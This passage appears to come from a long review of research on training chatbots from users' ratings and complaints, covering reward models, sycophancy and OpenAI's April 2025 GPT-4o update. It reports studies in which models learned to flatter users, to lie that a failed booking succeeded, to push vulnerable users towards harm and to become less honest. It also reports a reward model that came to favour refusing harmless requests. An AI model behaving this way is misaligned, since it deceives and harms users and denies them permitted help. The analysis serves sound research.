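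The method also assumes that, for a given question and answer, whether users like the answer is unrelated to how inclined they are to copy it. This would fail if the people asking the same question differed in both. Suppose half of them are programmers, of whom 90% like a terse answer and half of those copy it. Among the rest, 30% like it and a tenth of those copy it. Overall, 60% like the answer and 24% copy it. The average inclination to copy across both groups is 30%, so the method divides 24% by 30% and estimates that 80% like it. The estimate is biased towards the programmers' taste because they are more inclined to copy, even though the developer used the correct average rate.

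ImplicitRM assumes that copying means approval. Wang and colleagues mention misclicks as an exception, but people also copy faulty code to show a coworker what went wrong.

Their tests used simulated users. They took three datasets with ratings from annotators or AI models, including UltraFeedback, divided the answers into liked and disliked, and hid some of the likes. They then measured how well a reward model recovered the original labels. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM explained 52% of the variation in the labels, compared with 48% for the best rival method and 15% for a model that treated every answer without a recorded like as disliked. ImplicitRM's advantage over that last model was greatest when only a tenth of the likes were visible, which is encouraging because real users seldom react.

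However, the simulation adjusted the share of visible likes by hiding them at random. Real users probably copy factual answers much more often than casual replies, and this difference was a main reason for the method. A test on real actions would also need a different log, because WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain what people typed but not what they copied.

### Whether more users help

Two experiments tested the effect of learning from more people while keeping the amount of data the same. Peng and colleagues built two series of datasets of matching sizes, one with ten times as many users as the other. At every size, the reward model trained on more users scored higher on the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench. Jin and colleagues compared training on the 1,268 people in their training data, who had contributed a few conversations each, with training on ten people who had contributed many.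 The larger group gave higher win rates on held-out WildChat conversations, and the advantage grew as they added data.

This is good evidence that variety among users makes a model more robust. One person among ten supplies about a tenth of the data, so their odd habits can affect the whole model, while one among 1,268 supplies less than a thousandth. This variety is also an advantage over small annotation teams such as InstructGPT's 40 contractors.

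But more users also bring more topics. Ten people with long histories may keep making similar requests, so the larger group could have helped by supplying more varied requests, regardless of its members' preferences. To separate the two effects, researchers would need many people to judge answers to the same requests. Annotation projects can arrange this, but in conversation logs nearly every request has only one judge.

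Neither experiment shows that the model learned a representative set of preferences. Adding users reduces random error, as adding respondents does in a poll, but it doesn't make an unrepresentative sample representative. Suppose half of all people like detailed answers, but 80% of a website's users do. An estimate from ten randomly chosen users of the site would usually fall between 55% and 100%. With 1,268 users, it would usually fall between 78% and 82%, so the developer would be much more confident in an estimate that is still far from 50%.

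The tests couldn't have detected this problem. In RM-Bench, the right answers are set in advance, regardless of which users would prefer them. Jin and colleagues' 100 test users also came from WildChat, and all of them had at least ten conversations and had given substantial feedback. The higher win rates therefore show that training on more WildChat users improves results for WildChat's most active users. A stronger test would be to train on one population and measure the results on another, such as people who speak a language missing from the training data.

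### Testing only typical preferences

WildFeedback's test set deliberately leaves out unusual preferences by keeping only the most typical examples from each cluster of requests. Shi and colleagues explain that individual preferences can be very specific, and that they want a model to learn "the broader mode of all individuals' preferences", meaning the most common ones.

There is a reasonable case for leaving out preferences too rare to form a cluster. If one user wants every answer in rhyme, a general chatbot shouldn't be marked down for writing prose. Less common preferences that did form a cluster counted as much as popular ones, because Shi and colleagues took ten examples from each cluster regardless of its size.

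Within a cluster, though, the test drops the people who differ most from the others, and these differences can be large. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their messages. The table shows how many users leaned each way on four style questions.

| | More common preference | Less common preference | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Expert-level, 59.8% | Suitable for beginners, 24.1% | 16.1% |
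| Length | Expansive, 49.9% | Concise, 36.0% | 14.1% |
| Tone | Serious and formal, 84.5% | Casual and humorous, 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Structure | Clearly structured, 77.1% | Free-form, 9.1% | 13.8% |

A model that learned the more common preference on each question would write long, formal, structured answers for experts, though fairly few people may want that combination. Only half of these users clearly wanted long answers, so at most half could have clearly wanted all four qualities. If the four preferences were unrelated, about 19% would have wanted all four.

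Scores on a test built from typical examples could therefore improve while the chatbot became worse for the 36% who wanted shorter answers. The test also reflects the typical preferences only of people who used the free site and whose reactions GPT-4o detected, not of "all individuals". To find out whom the training helps, a developer could also test on a random sample of complaints and report the results separately for each group. WildChat records the language and country of each conversation, so a developer could compare Russian and English speakers this way, but not men and women, or younger and older users.

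## Do users approve of good answers, or only of answers they like?

Shi and colleagues list subjectivity as one of the problems with annotators' labels, and they expect learning from users to reduce it. Users know better than annotators what they wanted, but a complaint may reflect one person's taste, and users may praise an answer because it agrees with them. Feedback from more users partly averages out differences in taste, but it doesn't remove a preference for agreement that most users share.

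### Complaints that apply to everyone

Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and then says it should be vegan. The model should change the recipe for that user, but if training treats the complaint as a correction, the model will learn to leave out the cheese for everyone who asks for pasta. If the user instead complains that the cooking time is missing, adding it helps anyone who makes the dish.

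Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who use the vegan example, had Gemini 3 Flash classify the complaints they collected for their test of LLM judges as general, meaning they applied to everyone, or personal. Factual errors, logical flaws, safety problems and missing crucial information counted as general. Requests such as "Make it shorter" and anything that depended on the user's own circumstances counted as personal. The model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as general.

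The human annotator checked a sample of 165 verdicts, marked 7.3% as incorrect, and didn't know the subject well enough to judge another 6.7%. If the error rate is about 8% and all the errors went the same way, the true share of general complaints would be between 40% and 56%. But the annotator saw the model's verdict and reasoning before deciding, which probably made agreement more likely.

Li, Pan and colleagues, who developed SLIFT, found an even smaller share of general feedback. Of the message parts they classed as corrections or optional wishes, about 31% were corrections. They counted parts of messages instead of whole complaints and used a different model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Both suggest that user feedback contains a lot of personal preference.

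Users' personal tastes don't make their feedback worse than annotation, because a vegan who rejects a recipe for their own dinner is a better judge than a vegan annotator who marks down a stranger's recipe for containing cheese.

Separating personal complaints from general ones also requires an assumption about what most people want. In a country where few people eat pork, a complaint about bacon in a recipe would apply to nearly everyone who asked for one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' instructions class a request for a shorter answer as personal, even though some answers are too long for almost any reader. Which complaints count therefore depends on a language model's assumptions about the typical user, so this step brings back some of the AI judgement that user feedback was supposed to replace.

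### One model for everybody, or one for each person

A chatbot has to write in some style, even if complaints about style are personal. Among the WildChat users whose preferences Jin and colleagues summarised, 49.9% wanted expansive answers and 36.0% wanted concise ones. A developer can train one model on everyone's feedback or adapt the answers to each person.

Training one model for all users favours the majority by more than its size justifies, as in the earlier example of the AI judge that mildly preferred lists. If every user with a clear preference picked the length they like, they would choose the long answer 58% of the time. With the same assumptions as before (β = 0.1 and a model that at first writes each kind equally often), the ideal DPO model would write long answers about 96% of the time. Over a third of the users would nearly always get answers longer than they wanted, even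 though their feedback was in the training data.

Jin and colleagues use personas to adapt the answers instead. When o3 compared the new answers with ChatGPT's, it also gave separate scores for how well they suited the user's tastes and how well they followed the request. The table shows the win rates without and with a persona in the prompt.

| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Suits the user's tastes (%) | Follows the request (%) | Overall (%) |
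|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 38.2 → 39.8 | 30.6 → 29.2 | 32.5 → 31.3 |
| Trained on user-guided rewrites | 54.6 → 62.5 | 45.5 → 44.5 | 52.0 → 54.9 |
| Trained on user-based rewards | 61.0 → 62.3 | 46.8 → 44.7 | 51.3 → 52.5 |

The persona made the answers suit the user better but follow the request slightly less well. The same happened with the two comparison models that Jin and colleagues trained without user information. The losses were 0.5 to 2.1 points, and both models trained with user information still improved overall.

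A persona also has to be built from a user's history, which a new user doesn't have. Jin and colleagues found that some users wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick takeaways in everyday advice, and that other users' needs changed over time. A short summary can easily miss these differences. It is also not obvious how personalisation can separate a harmless taste from a liking for being told one is right.

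### Complaints about justified refusals

Peng and colleagues noticed that users in WildChat often objected when the chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request. They used gpt-oss-120b to find such cases among the complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data for their reward model, WildReward.

To see what this small correction did, they retrained the 4-billion-parameter model without it and tested both versions on pairs of answers from RM-Bench. For prompts that a chatbot should refuse, the reward model has to score the refusal above the answer that complies. For harmless prompts, it has to score the helpful answer higher. The table also shows the results without the 12,310 neutral reactions they had relabelled as positive.

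| Training data | Prompts to refuse (%) | Harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without the corrected refusals | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Without the relabelled neutral reactions | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Without either | 39.7 | 95.5 |

On prompts that should be refused, the uncorrected model gave the higher score to the answer that complied in 71.5% of the pairs, while guessing would do so in 50%. Its results on chat, mathematics and code were within one point of the corrected model's, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem.

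The correction raised the average of the two safety scores from 63% to 81%, which Peng and colleagues present as a clear improvement. But the corrected model also got 28% of the harmless pairs wrong, up from 3%, probably because it had learned to favor refusals too much. A chatbot trained with it might refuse reasonable requests, and users would be right to complain.

A few hundred labels probably had such a large effect because refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the WildChat answers they sampled were refusals, and about 2.5% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. If the WildChat rate also applies to WildReward's 186,000 answers, the data contained at most about 1,860 refusals, and the correction changed the labels of nearly a third of them or more. Before the correction, much of what the reward model learned about refusals came from people who had just been refused. The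 replacement labels came from gpt-oss-120b, so WildReward now depends on an AI model's judgment of what a chatbot should refuse.

Liu and colleagues also found that refusals were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among other answers, so most complaints are about something else. The refusal problem is serious only because it is concentrated in the cases where mistakes matter most.

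### What users praise

Praise has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 at random from each log, and used the Perspective API to estimate how toxic each prompt was. In both logs, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When they read some of these conversations, they saw that users tended to praise the chatbot for not refusing improper requests.

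The automatic detector used to find the praise often mistakes ordinary messages for feedback. Those messages would normally make the praise sample look more like the random one, so the difference in toxicity may be larger than measured.

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the prompts that led to praise had the lowest average quality. Many were attempts to talk the chatbot out of its safety rules, and users complimented it to encourage it. Such prompts had the highest average quality in WildChat, where Liu and colleagues suggest that users were praising good answers to concrete, challenging requests. Rewarding praised answers would therefore teach a model something useful if the data came from WildChat, but with LMSYS-Chat-1M it might teach the model to give in to pressure.

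Filtering for toxicity catches some of these cases. It won't catch praise for an answer that is polite, harmless in its wording and wrong.

### Do people rate agreeable answers higher?

Several experiments in 2026 compared how people rate chatbots that agree with them and chatbots that don't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set to approve or disapprove.

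Participants rated the approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the approving chatbot more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Discussing their own conflict with the approving chatbot also led people to rate themselves 25% more in the right and made them 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

One of the experiments also varied the tone of the replies. Warm, human-like wording made no significant difference to the quality ratings, so people seem to have responded to the approval and not just to friendliness. However, Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, so their participants may have disliked criticism more than they liked flattery.

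In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which they would most want to keep talking to. They chose the affirming chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

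In another of their experiments, 391 people rated the support they got from either the affirming or the neutral chatbot. The affirming one scored clearly higher on emotional support and on recognising their strengths, but not significantly higher on practical advice. So people can separate comfort from useful information when researchers ask about each, whereas a thumbs-up or a "thank you" mixes the two. Over three weeks of regular conversations, users of the affirming chatbot also rated their conversations as more helpful, and that rating is much closer to what a company would record.

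Neither experiment compared approval with accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared them using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, one was gently agreeable and one agreed even at the expense of the facts. Naveed and Fain first tested the versions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer.

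| Version | Correct after pressure (%) | Correct on MMLU-Pro, without pressure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9 | 53.0 |
| No special instructions | 59.6 | 54.3 |
| Gently agreeable | 44.7 | 53.6 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7 | 53.6 |

The four versions had about equal knowledge, as measured by MMLU-Pro, but differed greatly in how often they kept to a correct answer. Each of 200 people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version had been instructed to be respectful, but on five-point scales people rated it 0.78 points lower for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust than the version without special instructions. The other three versions, including the one that gave up almost every correct answer, got ratings similar to one another.

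If a company had chosen between the four versions by user ratings, it would have rejected the most reliable one and seen little difference among the other three. But the policy questions had no right answers, and the accuracy figures came from a separate test, so nobody in the experiment preferred an answer they knew to be false. The instructions also changed both that version's tone and its willingness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell which change people disliked.

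People don't reward flattery without limit. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants trusted the AI more and thought it more competent when its replies were neutral or affirming than when they were critical or sycophantic. Similarly, Naveed and Fain found that making an already agreeable chatbot more agreeable didn't raise its ratings. In these two studies, users marked down disagreement more reliably than they rewarded flattery. Feedback like that would teach a model to avoid contradicting people, though not necessarily to flatter them.

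This also matters for unsolicited feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' scheme for classifying reactions counts "That is incorrect" and "Are you sure?" as negative feedback. Users can send these messages after a correct answer, as the simulated user did in Naveed and Fain's test. A method that trains against every criticised answer would then teach the model to abandon correct answers. WildFeedback has a similar weakness, since its summaries describe what the user wanted, which is a wrong answer when the user is mistaken. To count how often this happens in a log, someone would have to check the disputed answers.

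### Do annotators have the same fault?

Preference data from other sources also lean slightly towards agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, the crowdworkers' choices in HH-RLHF, and Community Alignment, the dataset Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected in five countries. The grading took into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where the user was right and agreeing was therefore appropriate.

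A small bias can still grow during training, as the example of long and short answers shows. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some kinds of sycophancy become stronger after training on human preferences, but notes that this evidence is mostly observational and doesn't separate the possible causes.

HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena can't show how annotators compare with users, because the crowdworkers and visitors who rated the replies had written the messages themselves. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some reason to doubt that annotators are less drawn to agreement when they judge replies to a stranger's prompt, even though their own opinions aren't at stake. Approval raised quality ratings by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale when people discussed their own conflicts, and by 0.64 and 0.90 points when they only imagined being the person in the dispute.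 The experiments differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that imagined disputes produce a stronger bias. But annotators are often instructed to consider a request from the user's point of view, and doing so may well lead them to share the user's wish to be right.

Annotators have one advantage over users, because a developer can tell them to mark down answers that endorse a false belief and can check whether they do. A user whom a chatbot has just told that they owe their sister an apology has no such instructions, and may have good reasons of their own for clicking the thumbs-down.

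## Does training on user feedback break the feedback loop or start a new one?

One of Shi and colleagues' main arguments for user feedback is that it avoids the loop in which AI models judge AI models' answers and each generation picks up the quirks of the last. But language models still do most of the work of turning conversations into training data, so some of that loop remains. Learning from users can also create its own loop, because a model's answers influence what users believe, ask for and praise, and users' reactions then train the next model.

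### How much language models still do

The table shows who does each job in four methods that learn from users' messages. In hindsight self-distillation, the model compares the probabilities of its own words before and after it reads the user's reply.

| Method | Detects the feedback | Writes the preferred answer | Filters the data | Judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback | GPT-4o | GPT-4o or the model in training | GPT-4o (on-policy pairs only) and OpenAI's moderation tool | GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo |
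| WildReward | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 writes several, and WildReward picks one | gpt-oss-120b and a small text-similarity model | Answer keys and LLM judges |
| RLHI with user-guided rewrites | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Athene, a reward model | o3, GPT-4 Turbo and ten people |
| Hindsight self-distillation | The model in training | Nobody | Nobody, but GPT-4o had selected the conversations for the main run | LLM judges, a program and answer keys |

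The only people in the table are Jin and colleagues' ten judges, though some teams also checked samples of the labels by hand. Even tests that seem to measure users' opinions depend on a language model. Peng and colleagues tested whether WildReward could predict how users had reacted to 948 answers outside its training data, and it did clearly better than reward models trained on preference pairs. But they had classified those reactions with the same automatic procedure they used for the training data, so the test partly measures how well WildReward learned to predict gpt-oss-120b's classifications.

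Users contribute the requests and the reactions. Jin and colleagues sampled 500 requests from each of three datasets and measured the average distance in meaning between them, where 0 means identical. The average was 0.865 for their WildChat data, 0.848 for HelpSteer2 and 0.751 for HH-RLHF. HelpSteer2's prompts also came mostly from ChatGPT users, so real users seem to ask for a wider range of things than paid crowdworkers.

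Unlike AI labels, users' reactions contain information that no model supplied. But in WildFeedback and RLHI, the user who complained never sees the rewritten answer, so a language model determines what counts as a good one. Shi and colleagues contrast their method with earlier ones that rely on synthetic responses, but they also call their own preference pairs "semi-synthetic".

A model's habits can enter the data this way even if no user mentions them. Suppose GPT-4o writes 60% of its answers as lists and the older chatbot writes 40% as lists. If the two models choose formats independently, the preferred answer is a list and the dispreferred one is prose in 36% of pairs, and the reverse is true in 16%. The list is therefore preferred in 69% of the pairs where the formats differ. Complaints about lists would reduce this bias only if GPT-4o followed them when it rewrote the answer.

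The on-policy version of WildFeedback mostly avoids this problem because the same model writes both answers. Self-distillation avoids it more completely because the model changes only as much as the user's message shifts its probabilities. But the model being trained also interprets the message, so it can reinforce its own misreadings. In all four methods, the old loop is weaker than with AI labels because every round includes something a person wrote, but a language model still interprets that text.

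All four methods learned from fixed logs of conversations with ChatGPT, so none of these experiments could show how users react to the newly trained model. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations, and Peng and colleagues suggest updating reward models with new interactions.

Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated continuous learning with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the user and the judge. Over 1,500 exchanges, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones. They also show that, under idealised assumptions, self-distillation serves whoever is talking to the model:

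$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = r(x, y) - \log Z(x, y)$$

The left side is the learning signal for a whole answer y to the conversation x, given the user's next message o. On the right, r is how much this user values the answer, and Z is a normalising term. The method therefore rewards agreement when the user values it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' ratings. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

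According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT and changed how memory and fresher data were used.

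Although each change had looked beneficial alone, OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards them.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings have 30% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.69. If one change raises that weight to 35%, the honest answer still wins, by 0.72 to 0.705. If a second change of the same size raises it to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A developer who tested each change separately would miss this reversal.

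OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up data contributed. OpenAI also says that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an established part of how it trains its models. If so, the April update may have changed how OpenAI used the ratings in training rather than introducing them.

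The tests before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI ran A/B tests, which compare users of a new version with other users, and measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it. But the tests relied partly on the same kind of rating that the update had trained the model to earn, so they were poorly suited to showing that those ratings rewarded the wrong thing.

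Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it will add such tests and block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

In its earlier statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change may not be enough, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who talked to an affirming chatbot for three weeks still rated their conversations as more helpful.

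OpenAI's sycophantic update is the best real-world evidence that training on user feedback can go wrong, because it involved a widely used product and real ratings. But it shows only one turn of the feedback loop, because OpenAI withdrew the model within days, before it could train a successor on users' reactions. The feedback also came from buttons, which record less about what a user wanted than a written complaint does.

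### Learning to manipulate simulated users

Months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied what happens when the feedback loop repeats many times. The researchers started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which its makers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its answers. The researchers then used KTO to train it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

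They created about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. Language models played the users, with instructions that determined what they would reward.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as theft or drug use | To encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a ticket, when the booking tool fails | Apparent success, since the user can't see the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or steer the user away from booking |
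| Advice on whether to try something risky | A good experience after the user tries it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because the model could find new strategies only through random variation in its answers, and its earlier safety training discouraged the strategies that earned the best ratings. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

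The booking setting is the most plausible of the four because it only requires users who can't see that the tool failed, not users who are gullible or want something harmful. Kongsilp found the same weakness in the simulated web shop, where customers thanked the assistant for tasks it hadn't completed.

Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers also made all but a few of the therapy users sensible. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give those users harmful answers and behaved properly with the rest. The opening message briefly described the user, and the vulnerable ones seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The results held when the description didn't call them gullible. The effect showed little sign of fading when fewer than 2% of users were vulnerable.

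When a model can't tell users apart, the majority's preference wins out over unusual tastes, and 2% of users would hardly affect the model. But a model that can recognise the 2% gets the best ratings by treating them differently, and ratings from the other 98% don't discourage this. Memory features and user personas can supply the information needed to recognise them. Personalisation based on ratings could therefore harm the people whose feedback is least reliable, without the average user noticing.

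Williams and colleagues think paid annotators are harder to exploit than users because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The exception is when annotators chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did for HH-RLHF.

They tried two ways of preventing the harm. First, they mixed ordinary safety data, from HH-RLHF and a similar dataset, into every round of training. This had little effect on the therapy model's behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tested four versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the harmful conversations as negative examples. The filters often helped, but none was best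 in every setting.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about its success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. This is harder to detect, because a remark about bad weather in New York could be honest advice. GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the harmful answers in the therapy and political settings, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the other two settings, GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise the harm.

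Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, even in models trained entirely on vulnerable users. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's scores without making it much less harmful. A company that relied on such benchmarks could easily conclude that it had fixed the problem.

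These results show what training does when users of a certain kind exist, and the researchers decided what those users were like. They admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. They didn't test real users because collecting ratings after every round would have been expensive and exposing people to these models might be unethical. The experiments are good evidence about how training on feedback changes the model, but they don't show how many people would reward manipulation.

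### Does the dishonesty spread?

Williams and colleagues measured behaviour mainly in the settings where the model had trained. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether biased users could also make a model less honest elsewhere. The researchers created 50 therapy scenarios and about 20,000 opening messages. GPT-4o-mini played either a benign user or one with harmful attitudes, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 played the therapist. After each conversation the simulated user rated the answers, and the researchers trained the model either on the 10,000 best-rated conversations or, using KTO, on both the best and the worst.

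They then used DeceptionBench, which measures how often a model's reasoning matches what it believes but its final answer contradicts that belief. The untrained model did this 26.9% of the time.

| Share of biased users | Deception after fine-tuning on the best-rated conversations (%) | Deception after KTO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| 10% | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 20% | 28.8 | 30.2 |
| 50% | 33.5 | 31.5 |
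| 100% | 36.5 | 32.2 |

The evidence is weak for the claim in the paper's summary that the model can become more dishonest when only 10% of users are biased. The detailed percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so the increase from 27.9% to 30.5% is roughly five answers. The rate then falls when the share of biased users doubles to 20%. The two training methods also have identical results in every category at 0%, which suggests that the table reports one run twice. The increase at 100% is larger and more convincing, but no company's users are all biased.

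On MASK, a test of whether models contradict their beliefs under pressure, the effect was clearer at low shares of biased users. When 5% of users were biased, the honesty score for stating facts fell from 47.8 to 44.9 with fine-tuning and from 48.0 to 41.4 with KTO. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can't capture the diversity of real ones and that truly biased participants would be hard to recruit. They also ran only one round of training, so the experiment can't show whether dishonesty would keep growing.

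### Do users' ideas narrow?

In the experiments with simulated users, the users' preferences stayed fixed while the model changed. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider what happens when users change too. They suggest that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with apparent authority and then relearn them from the people they have convinced, until a whole population settles on a false belief.

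Their mathematical model has one AI and a group of users who all want to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every user takes a noisy measurement. The AI combines all the users' current beliefs and announces the result, and each user combines that announcement with their own measurements. The users treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. Then the AI learns from their inflated confidence, and the process repeats.

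The outcome depends on how much the users and the AI trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated belief, λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, and N − 1 the number of users. The users settle on the right answer if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1. If it is above 1, they become more and more confident in an answer that isn't exactly right. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are above 0.1.

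The product is the share of a piece of evidence that returns after each trip from the users to the AI and back. If the product is 0.9, the evidence returns at 90% of its strength after the first trip, 81% after the second, and so on, so people eventually count each piece about ten times. This makes them overconfident, but old and new evidence end up with similar weight and the average is still right. If the product is 1.1, each piece of evidence grows by 10% on every trip, and after 50 trips it counts 117 times as much as it did at first. The earliest evidence then always outweighs the latest, and new evidence can't correct it.

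The theorem guarantees only that the final belief won't be exactly right, so it could still be close. With many users, errors in their early measurements partly cancel. The threshold also depends on how the AI combines beliefs. If it averaged the beliefs of 100 users, giving each a weight of 0.01, the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would happen only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and the AI's own sources of knowledge would work against lock-in.

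They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on a topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the 100 then revised their views according to how much they had to trust it. On all four topics, opinions that began spread out gathered near one end of the scale. This shows that language models acting as people can behave like the mathematical model, but it is weak evidence about how people behave.

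Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat. They removed 97,809 of its 837,989 conversations because they looked like automated use, then extracted the ideas in users' messages and measured how closely related those ideas were, focusing on the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. If models trained on newer human data narrow people's thinking, the diversity of ideas should start to fall faster whenever the website switches to a newer version of GPT. The diversity of these value-laden ideas did turn downwards at all three switches they could test.

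The rest of the evidence is mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden ideas fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other differences, all six measures of diversity fell after the switches, but only two declines were statistically significant.

A new version of GPT also differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. It may attract different people or suit different tasks, and Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. They describe WildChat as free of self-selection bias, which is hard to accept because its users had to find the website and agree to publish their messages. The log covers about a year and only a few new versions, so even a real decline would show at most the beginning of lock-in. A company could test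 the hypothesis better by randomly assigning users to a model that had learned from recent conversations or one that hadn't.

### When different users train different models

The lock-in model assumes that everybody talks to the same AI. If people instead choose between competing chatbots, and each company learns from its own customers, the models could move apart. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) breaks this process into three steps. People with different politics must choose different models, their feedback must push those models apart, and the differences must influence which model people choose next.

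The evidence for people's choices comes from a separate experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points at first and 19.9 points in a later task that paid participants for accurate answers. Participants returned to a model they had previously preferred in 71% of cases. These are real people's choices, though they were made in an experiment.

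To test the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues used DPO to train two copies of the same model on the preferences of synthetic users. The questions came from OpinionQA, the collection of American survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. For one copy, 90% of the synthetic users preferred the answers most popular among Democrats and 10% preferred those most popular among Republicans. For the other copy, the percentages were reversed. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ.

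The two copies of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. The copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers more popular with Democrats in all five runs of each model. Some of the disagreement may still be random, because the researchers didn't measure how much two copies trained on the same mix would differ. With gentler training, the copies differed on 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

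The 90–10 split is also much more extreme than the gaps in the choice experiment. Törnberg and colleagues chose it to test whether the mechanism works at all, not to estimate how far today's chatbots have moved apart.

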